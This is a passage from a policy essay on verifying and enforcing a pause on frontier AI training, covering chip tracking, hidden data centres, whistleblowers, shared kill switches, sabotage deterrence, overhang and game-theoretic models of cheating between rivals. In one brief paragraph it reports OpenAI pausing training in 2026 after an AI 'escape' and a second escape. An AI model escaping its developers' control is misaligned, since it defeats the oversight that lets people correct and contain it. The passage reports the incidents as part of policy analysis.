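| Jointly trusted data centre | Proposals | Hardware and security that both sides trust | 1–6 years |

### Finding the chips and the building

B first needs 10,000 chips that A does not know about, and new ones would be hard to get. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. If a factory refused to allow this, the parties could halt production there.

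Older chips are the weak point in detection. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more work to identify many of the others but leave around a million unaccounted for. B needs only 1% of those, or about 10,000 chips.

If B took the chips from its declared stock instead, random checks would probably reveal it. Suppose B has registered a million chips and 10,000 are missing. Inspectors who ask to see 300, picked at random, have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. This works only if each chip has an identity that B cannot copy.

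A server at a known place could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip has to sign the reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips protect their keys well enough against a capable state. If a chip stopped replying, A would at least have a reason to investigate.

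B also has to house the chips without being noticed. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. A building that small with that much cooling looks unusual from above, because only about 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. One researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But B will try to hide the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

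Power records have similar limits. Data centres, unlike offices, use electricity steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and many factories. By one 2023 estimate, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of which would presumably not be in breach. A can use satellites and power records to list places to investigate, but not to find out what the computers inside are doing.

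Better algorithms make small sites matter more. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They think a search might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips were dangerous.

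Once A suspects one of B's buildings, it can ask to look inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host may not refuse, though no member has ever used this power. Inspectors in B's building could count the chips, install cameras and have the machines switched off. They would need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. If B refuses, A still does not know what is inside, but nuclear inspectors have long treated a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

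### Cheating inside a declared data centre

B could mix the forbidden run with permitted work in a declared building and so avoid the trouble of a secret one. Inspectors would then find every chip in its place and would have to determine what the chips had been computing.

The most direct record would come from the chips themselves. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used to produce a model, and special start-up software could stop the chip from running unless it kept such records. Developers have already released a limited version of these certificates. But B owns and holds the chips, and has a strong incentive to tamper with them. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in comparable security features of its own and AMD's products. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of four million new H100s at $120 billion.

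Separate devices avoid some of this, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and attach them to existing chips. A network tap records a sample of the data that passes between chips, and analysts check whether it fits the work B has declared. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. Sensors are simpler, but they only take outside measurements, such as power and heat. If B declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and uses a tenth of them for the forbidden run, sensors that measure total computing to within 5% should reveal the difference, but sensors with a 15% margin might not. Baker and colleagues think such sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared work.

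Sensors show how much computing took place, but B could still lie about what it was for. Inspectors could therefore repeat randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If they got roughly the same results, B probably did the work it claimed. They would need further tests to detect records B had invented.

The quickest technical option may be to make the chips unsuitable for large training runs. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions in text does. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Customers could keep using existing models, although services that handle images or video might suffer. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods for governments that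 need something soon, because it uses mostly existing equipment and inspectors don't need to see B's code. It would become less reliable if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections.

### People who would know

The secret run also needs people, any of whom might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people has a 1% chance of telling an inspector, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 94%. With 20 people it is 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another and B would choose them for their loyalty. Still, the gap between them shows how much less likely a whistleblower programme would be to detect a breach if AI took over most of the work and fewer people were needed.

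Governments can make informing more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add a promise of asylum for an informant's whole family. Baker and colleagues also want employees to meet inspectors regularly in person, so that an employer cannot easily keep the two groups apart. Inspectors could use the same meetings to interview employees, and those trying to hide a breach might contradict one another.

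Informants can reveal what years of other work have missed. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors, who learned of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But A can hardly base an agreement on the hope that someone close to B's leaders will defect.

Embedded evaluators would not see B's secret work, but they might notice its effects. Experienced engineers might leave for a project that nobody will explain, or a new model might be much better than its declared training would account for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who stays for years learns what is normal at a site, which METR's team could hardly do during its eleven weeks with Anthropic's data.

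Evaluators would be especially useful in an agreement between companies, because companies have no spies or satellites to check on one another. The rivals would have to trust the evaluators, so a regulator or a joint body should appoint them.

### Ideas need fewer chips

An agreement may also restrict research, to stop new algorithms from undermining a limit on compute. A research restriction is much harder to check than a compute limit. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. B could keep that many chips in an ordinary office, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world.

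Many ideas that work in small experiments, such as those on eight chips, fail in large ones. To find out which ideas still work at scale, and then to train a powerful model with them, B has to use a larger and more visible group of chips. Scher suggests reviewing the code of all substantial training runs on monitored chips for methods that nobody had used before. B could still use a secret discovery in a secret data centre, but using it in its largest declared data centres would risk exposure.

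Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best hope of finding secret projects. For known companies, the most useful would be automatic checks, in which an AI system reads research code and alerts a person only if it finds something suspicious. Other measures are cheap but weak. For example, five employees from different departments could regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research, which would make an honest company more careful but would hardly stop a determined government.

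Enforcement is easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can push the frontier forward, and most would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that worldwide effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. That advantage could disappear once AI systems can do the research themselves, because B would then need chips but hardly any human experts, and anyone can copy an AI researcher. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, and inspectors could examine what the models on declared chips were working on, though they could not do this in a data centre they had not found.

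Some of these checks could do serious harm. Scher acknowledges that a government could use software that monitors scientists' computers to harass its critics or suppress legitimate research. This risk is a good reason to restrict compute first and to ban research only where the compute limit would otherwise fail.

### When proof gives away secrets

Even if B intends to comply, it may not want inspectors. Inspections have to show enough to convince A that B is not cheating, but what they show may also help A defeat B. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

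The first part of their model explains how closely A has to watch. In each period, B can start a secret weapons effort that costs *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding. If it does not succeed, A notices it with probability τ. Let *S* be the most that A can offer B for complying, and *G* what B gains from success compared with being punished. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, B will comply when

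[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. With invented values of *S* = 20, *G* = 100, *k* = 2 and λ = 0.1, A has to detect at least a third of unsuccessful efforts in each period. If λ doubles to 0.2, the requirement rises to 88%. So an agreement needs much stricter monitoring as AI speeds up AI research and a secret project needs less time to succeed.

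The second part sets an upper limit on openness. If inspections reveal too much, A will do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement, and B will foresee this and refuse. A deal is possible only if some level of openness is high enough for A and low enough for B. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, A and B could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was.

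Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The obstruction looked like guilt and helped to bring about the invasion of 2003. Under a joint limit on AI development, a state that refuses an inspection may likewise be innocent.

The battleship treaty of 1922 avoided the problem because spies could count battleships without anyone's permission. Between the wars, Britain resisted wider arms limits partly because inspectors might have discovered how weak its forces were. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in nearly every negotiation between the superpowers during the Cold War. The three arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, although that figure does not measure how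 much of the spending resulted from the conflict over inspections.

A country can look for a rival's large data centres from space, but to learn what the chips are doing, it has to examine the machines that hold the rival's model weights and algorithms, the very secrets the inspecting country would want to steal. A data centre's location is less sensitive, though it could help the inspecting country choose targets for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

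Engineers have suggested ways to answer A's question without showing A anything else. In *confidential computing*, a chip encrypts the data it is working on and runs only a program that both sides have approved. B supplies its model and A its tests, and neither sees the other's material. The program outputs only whether the model passed. That answer is one bit of information, and the weights of a large model fill trillions, so B can be fairly sure that A is not copying the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on private computing.

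The method requires a chip that both countries trust, which is difficult when one of them may have designed or made it. Baker and colleagues suggest using a jointly guarded data centre instead. Country A provides and protects the computers so that it can trust the tests. Country B controls the surrounding rooms, supervises the staff and limits what information leaves. Both countries could also take apart a random sample of the taps and sensors to look for hidden functions.

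These methods protect B's model much better than they hide B's position in the race. If a test shows that B is far below the limit, A also learns how far behind B is, just as inspections might have revealed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. B could reduce this problem by agreeing to a test that reports only whether its model is above or below the limit, but technology cannot remove every reason for refusing inspectors.

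In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may hedge by signing an agreement with little monitoring, while those that expected to be deceived may take a chance on one with intensive verification. If the same applies to AI, governments should have the technical methods of verification ready before an opportunity arises.

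### From suspicion to punishment

Suppose A finds B's building after ten days, and B says it is for weather forecasting. A could ask for documents, then for an inspection, and then for a temporary shutdown while experts investigate. Baker and colleagues recommend raising the pressure in steps like these when the evidence is unclear. Under Scher and colleagues' draft timetable, an explanation and an inspection would take about six days if the Executive Council agreed at once, so A could still act before the run passed the limit. But if A had learned of the building from a spy, it might have to choose between showing its evidence and protecting the spy.

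The simplest punishment is to resume the race. A can do this without anyone's permission, and it is unlikely to start a war by itself. But B may not believe the threat if both countries consider AI very dangerous. A would then do better to keep pausing, as in the earlier payoff table when a disaster meant a loss of 500, and B would know that. Resuming is also a slow punishment, because B already has a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, and A can't stop B's training by starting its own.

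Sanctions are a more credible threat, because governments impose them often and can start with small ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes severe economic sanctions as the baseline for enforcement, but notes that there are few concrete proposals and that the penalties would have to be very strong. This is partly because sanctions do not stop the training run. If B expects to keep what it gains from cheating and sees a 50% chance that A will find out, the sanctions must cost B more than twice that gain to deter it. If B thinks superintelligence will make it the dominant power, there may be no trade penalty large enough.

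A ban on chip sales would also come too late for this run, since B already has its 10,000 chips. It could make the next run harder, especially if every country in the supply chain took part. Sanctions are less likely than an attack to lead to war, though a country that expects to lose its supply of chips may become more willing to take risks over Taiwan, where most of them come from.

A could make sanctions more credible by announcing them in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends this for a related problem, the theft or sabotage of American AI systems, and considers the lack of a national deterrence strategy a significant gap. It proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a short, less specific public warning. A public warning could also deter breaches of a shared limit, but if it is too vague for B to know which breaches A will punish, B may start with small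 ones to find out.

### Shared keys

Jointly held keys could stop the run itself. Each chip would have a licence to work for a fixed time or number of operations, after which it would need a new digital signature. If A and B both had to sign, either could stop the other's chips by refusing. With one-week licences, if A refused to renew the licences for B's chips after ten days, those chips would stop by the seventeenth day, well before the limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some kind of kill switch.

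This threat is easier to believe than most, because A only has to withhold a signature. But the keys work only on chips that have the locks, so B's hidden stock of older chips would keep running unless the parties had already found and modified them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that licences for existing chips would take one to three years and, without extra protection such as cameras, would probably not withstand an attack by a state. New chips with stronger locks would take longer to design, and then more than a year to make up most of the world's supply.

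The rule for using the keys matters as much as the technology. If either country can refuse to renew, A could shut down B's hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute, and B might treat that as an act of war. If both must agree to a shutdown, B can veto its own punishment. A panel that includes other countries could decide by majority, but A and B would both have to accept that they might be outvoted. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder version, in which B issues its own licences and A can see them but cannot block them. B would lose much less control, but A would need another way to punish a breach.

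### Threats of sabotage

The most aggressive response to a breach is to sabotage the offending project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain total dominance through AI. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. No treaty is necessary, because each state acts to protect its own survival.

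A successful cyberattack on B's building would stop or delay the run within the month, and A might be able to deny responsibility. Most governments would believe a threat of such an attack. They would be less likely to believe a threat of a missile strike if B had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

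*The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that a system of restraint probably needs credible deterrence, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to force. It adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. This is plausible for sanctions and perhaps for cyberattacks. It is much less convincing for air strikes, because risking a nuclear war is a far graver decision than giving up a new model.

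To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them and explain in advance how they would escalate. These measures would reduce the chance of a mistake and the number of deaths in an attack. However, a remote data centre that rivals can identify is also easier to bomb, so a state that takes the threat seriously has a reason to hide or fortify its projects.

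*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says secrecy threatens both deterrence by sabotage and a jointly controlled off switch. A state cannot sabotage a project it does not know about, and it cannot be sure that no secret project exists. The paper suggests early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. These would solve part of the problem, but the sabotage threat would then depend on the kind of cooperation it was supposed to make unnecessary.

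Critics also doubt that the threat would make anyone safer. *Against racing to AGI* finds it unclear whether deterrence would, on balance, raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI or the risk of nuclear escalation. If B learned to defend its computers against hackers, A would have only military force left and would have to decide quickly whether to use it. An attack could also prevent a later agreement. *The Closing Window* warns that a long conflict could rule out cooperation even if both sides came to see AI as a threat to their existence, and that each might then race harder in the hope of a decisive military advantage.

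Threats of sabotage also make inspections harder to accept. An inspector who learns where B's chips are and how their power supply works also learns how to disable them, and Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect this kind of information. A could ease this conflict by promising never to attack a declared data centre that admits inspectors. Declaring its sites would then make B safer, but A would still have to find any undeclared ones.

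## Does a pause stop the race or only postpone it?

Suppose A and B both comply with a two-year pause until its last day. By then they own far more chips, their researchers have two years' worth of ideas to try, and each expects the other to start training the next morning. According to the *overhang argument*, capabilities will then jump and the race will resume faster than before.

The size of the jump depends on whether a lab that resumes large training runs returns to its old rate of progress or catches up with where it would have been without the pause, a question from AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). Suppose AI normally gains 10 points a year on some scale and the pause lasts two years. If labs return to the old rate, every later model arrives two years late. If they instead make up the missing 20 points in six months, people get two extra years with the old models, but the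 next 20 points come four times as fast as usual.

### The argument of 2023

In 2023 a group of people who all considered AI dangerous debated online about pausing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it could work or whether it would help. One of the main objections was overhang, because chips would keep improving almost as fast during a ban on large training runs.

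Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, estimates that after a ten-year pause the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing power, if the price trend from 2006 to 2021 continued. Over that period, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. Lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, since the compute available to developers would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose thinks that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because gradual progress lets developers use each well-tested generation of models to help align the next.

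More recent estimates are much larger because they count the total stock of chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, objects that Plan A, with its five-year pause, would hold back software while the world's compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, this ten-thousandfold increase would make research about a hundred times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2040, both countries could then be in a far more dangerous race than the one they had stopped.

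### Could governments limit the chips too?

The most direct reply is to restrict chip production as well. One reader of *Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay drafted in August 2023, preferred this to limits on training, because a developer can make up for a delay in software more easily than for a five-year delay to a chip factory. Belrose considered hardware politically harder to restrict, since people also use graphics chips for games and science. This is less of an obstacle now, because governments could restrict only the chips built for large data centres, which come from very few factories. But the limits that Amodei, Altman and Pachocki proposed in 2026 apply to models and training, not to chip production.

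A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that builds up during a pause and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when development resumes. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build much more hardware. Someone who fears an overhang should want fewer chips. The supplement adds that racing might not prevent a jump anyway, because an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms that let thousands of smarter systems run on the same machines.

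Plan A lets the chips accumulate but tries to make the build-up reversible. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that the rival would control, and data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new compute without killing anyone. The plan's name for this, according to Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is mutually assured compute destruction. Such destruction would remove the extra chips but not the ideas that researchers had collected. The arrangement could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a country that expected the deal to fail would want to disable its rival's chips before losing its own.

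### Would the money and the talent leave?

*Against argument from overhang risk* gives another reason to doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause. If governments banned large training runs, companies would invest less in chips, data centres and research, and fewer people would enter the field. These inputs to progress would therefore grow more slowly during the pause.

Some historical evidence supports this reply. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and resumed in earnest only in 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. Records then rose very fast for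 two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare partly because investors and skilled workers move on, and partly because governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting rules.

AI in 2026 differs from most of these technologies in how much money its existing products make. As some readers of the 2023 essay pointed out, people would keep buying chips to run old models even if nobody could train new ones. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. But OpenAI also had an operating loss of $12.3 billion, and the investors who cover such losses are presumably paying for future models. A ban on training those models would probably reduce investment substantially but not end it.

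A pause would not slow the growth of available compute straight away. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to obtain it. Data centres already under construction when a pause began would therefore open during it, even if investors had lost interest by then. The argument that lower investment would limit the overhang, meaning the compute built up for use after the pause, is therefore stronger for a ten-year pause than for a one-year pause, though the overhang from a single year would also be smaller.

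### What the extra time is worth

Supporters of a pause can accept some overhang if researchers use the time well. Belrose doubted that they would. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on, and Belrose thinks their theories did little good and may have misled the field. On this view, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would bring back the same stagnation.

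That objection is weaker now, because models in 2026 already misbehave in ways that researchers can study. It still affects when to pause. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, so that researchers have the best possible models to work with. But that moment is hard to recognise before it has passed.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small test of how a developer uses the time a pause provides. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had shifted resources towards safety. A second escape and a second pause followed in September. Both pauses were short and covered only OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about overhang, but the second escape suggests that one round of repairs may not be enough.

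### The risk of having a system and the risk of building the next

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 distinction between *state risk* and *step risk*. State risk comes from having an AI system of a given capability in the world, and it adds up month by month. Step risk comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it adds up with each gain in capability, however long that gain takes.

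A pause immediately removes step risk, the risk from building a more capable system, because nobody is building one. State risk, the risk from using existing systems, remains while people keep using them and falls only as safety measures improve. Suppose the current model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each month, and building the next one has a 20% chance. Waiting a year without learning anything raises the total risk to about 25%. If a year of safety research cuts the step risk to 15%, the total is about 20%, the same as without the wait. The pause lowers the total risk only if the research reduces risk by more than that.

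Gan also applies the distinction to overhang, with a result that partly favours pausing. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If the lab pauses for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times the compute. It then moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels, so it spends less time exposed to state risk at each. Even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab is waiting with a model that is already dangerous. A surgical pause would also come late, so it is worthwhile only if safety research makes progress during it.

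This result holds only if a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. Gan acknowledges that if the risk of each step rises more than proportionally with speed, rapid catch-up could make a pause harmful. Belrose's case depends on this effect, since developers who rush through several generations of models have little time to test any of them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

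The race can also restart before a pause is due to end. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after 12 months. This is twice its original lag, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

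In a simplified version with constant research speed, a follower that starts 100 points behind at first closes the gap by 16.7 points a month, 13.3 of them through diffusion. After six months, 31 points remain and diffusion adds only about 4 points a month, so closing the rest takes another six months.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan takes it and the size of the lead from judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Gan then calculates that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, which leaves the follower doing only about as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute.

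A leader that pauses alone can therefore stop for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it spends that time on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. A joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%. But these figures hold only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the second country's project remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 94% after the lone pause and 79% after the 24-month joint pause. A monthly risk ceiling that binds only the leader raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and both have dangerous systems.

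During a joint pause the capability gap stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that the speed of a country's own research grows with the square root of compute, so that speed doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader's time to respond shrinks by the same amount, even while both sides comply.

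To find out when a country would gain by cheating on the agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 1 for a joint race, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 0.6 for staying paused while its rival breaks out. If the rival discovers a breakout in time, it resumes development too, and the cheat gets only the joint-race payoff of 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

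Inspectors must discover a violation within the response window. As the window shrinks, they have to work faster, which raises the cost of monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing. Given the monitoring cost Gan assumes, inspectors can work fast enough within that limit only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and cooperation is no longer stable after that.

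### Which assumptions matter?

The table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes. Most of the figures are Gan's, and those in the last two rows come from applying the same formulas to other values.

| Change in the assumptions | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
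| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| More compute also speeds up a secret breakout by the leader | 12.4 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress | 8.0 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and does all its own research | Never starts |
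| Control over AI is worth 6 instead of 4 | About 12 |
| Control over AI is worth 3 | About 30 |

Verified safety research makes the joint pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and can afford to spend more on monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for nearly all of Gan's 36-month pause. A new breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

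The speed of AI development hardly matters, but the cost of monitoring can decide whether there is an agreement at all. Gan had no data on this cost and no evidence of how much a government values control over AI. The similarity of the rivals matters just as much as the cost of monitoring. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the agreement to start unless monitoring were cheaper. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore little reassurance for two evenly matched companies or countries.

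Compute growth may be slower than Gan assumes. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, while Epoch AI estimated that the dollar value of OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If the computing power bought per dollar also grew at Belrose's rate, total computing power would double roughly every eight months, and cooperation would last somewhat longer. If governments stopped compute growth, the response window would not shrink, which is another argument for limiting chips as well as training.

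The 32% chance of discovery may also be too low for a real government. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated would still go undetected 68% of the time. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause, even at the start. On Gan's numbers, a government that insisted on 90% would never sign.

Gan also sets the payoffs so that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive defeat, but the model's simulation does not fully support this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. The leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6, because it can do far more research once it restarts. The response window therefore matters most if a temporary lead is enough to win, for example by allowing a crippling cyberattack.

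Finally, the payoffs assume a 40% chance that a joint race ends in catastrophe, half the chance in Gan's simulation. At the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race against a cheat, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The month in which an agreement fails is therefore very uncertain, but the response window shrinks regardless of these payoffs.

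### When would the race not restart?

If the reasons for racing remain during a pause, the race will probably resume when it ends. The nuclear powers still distrusted one another in 1961, and they went back to testing within weeks. AI developers would also resume with more chips than they had when they stopped.

Solving the main safety problems would make a new race less dangerous but would not necessarily prevent one. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety research that cut the yearly hazard from 0.3 to 0.2 would make racing a stable outcome again, and at 0.05 both companies would do better by racing than by pacing. Partial success could therefore restart a race that is still dangerous. Complete success could leave companies competing to sell safe products, though governments might still race for military advantage. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely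 if alignment remains unsolved, and that Kokotajlo expects it to remain unsolved under current conditions.

Lasting institutions could prevent the race from restarting even if the danger remained. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of hazard, companies race only because they expect each other to, and a pause can change those expectations if it ends with working inspections and an agreed slower pace. But the institutions have to be ready in time, and Scher and Thiergart expect some of the inspection tools to take years. Gan's agreement could last almost to its planned end if such tools halved the cost of monitoring before month 19, but it might already have collapsed if they arrived in the third year. Heninger is probably right that temporary bans within one country often leave permanent rules behind, but no government can make a rival state keep such rules.

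A smaller prize for winning would weaken the motive to race. In Gan's model, if control over AI is worth 2 instead of 4, a successful breakout gains a country no more than cooperation does, so neither country has a reason to cheat. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, when rivals are level, halving the winner's advantage lowers the loss at which a joint pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.3, and the loss at which it becomes the only stable outcome from 8.9 to 3.9. Rivals could shrink the prize by sharing AI's benefits, as Plan A does with other countries. But a promise to share after the race is hard to trust if the winner will be strong enough to break it. The sharing would have to start during the pause, while each side could still respond if the other stopped.

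## What can restraint achieve if China or another rival stays out?

Sharing AI's benefits during a pause can influence a rival only if it takes part, and by early December 2026 China had not agreed to limit its AI development. If the United States and its allies held back without China, the time they gained would depend on how far ahead they were and whether they could also slow China down.

### How long is the lead?

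On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American, according to the benchmark comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Kimi is also the best model whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders with enough chips can run something as good as the closed models roughly three months later. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

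The lead is longer in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts it at six to seven months. Software companies can use the leading models during that time to fix flaws before open-weight models can find them. All these figures exclude unreleased models, so the real gap between American and Chinese developers could be larger or smaller.

If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued at the current American pace, China would catch up in about three months. That is long enough to fix security problems, but far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. The table shows how long a three-month lead would last if American companies only slowed down, or if something held China back as well. It gives China's pace relative to the current American pace and does not account for what Chinese companies learn from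 American models.

| | China at full pace | China at 75% | China at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies stop | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| American companies go at half pace | 6 months | 12 months | Indefinitely |

If something holds China back, American companies can use their lead to gain more time for safety work by slowing down than by stopping. With China at 75% of full pace, stopping gains them four months. Working at half pace gains them six, because they spend 12 months on development that would otherwise have taken six. To gain a full year, they would need China's pace to fall to 25% if they stopped, or to stay at about 63% for two years if they worked at half pace. If China is not held back at all, both approaches gain three months.

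Chinese companies learn from American ones, so a pause would probably slow them somewhat. If diffusion were as strong as in Gan's simplified example, a rival that had been keeping pace three months behind would need just under four months to catch up. The leader in Gan's example could pause alone for 12 months, but it started six months ahead, and its rival did little research of its own.

### Wait for China, slow down within the lead, or go first

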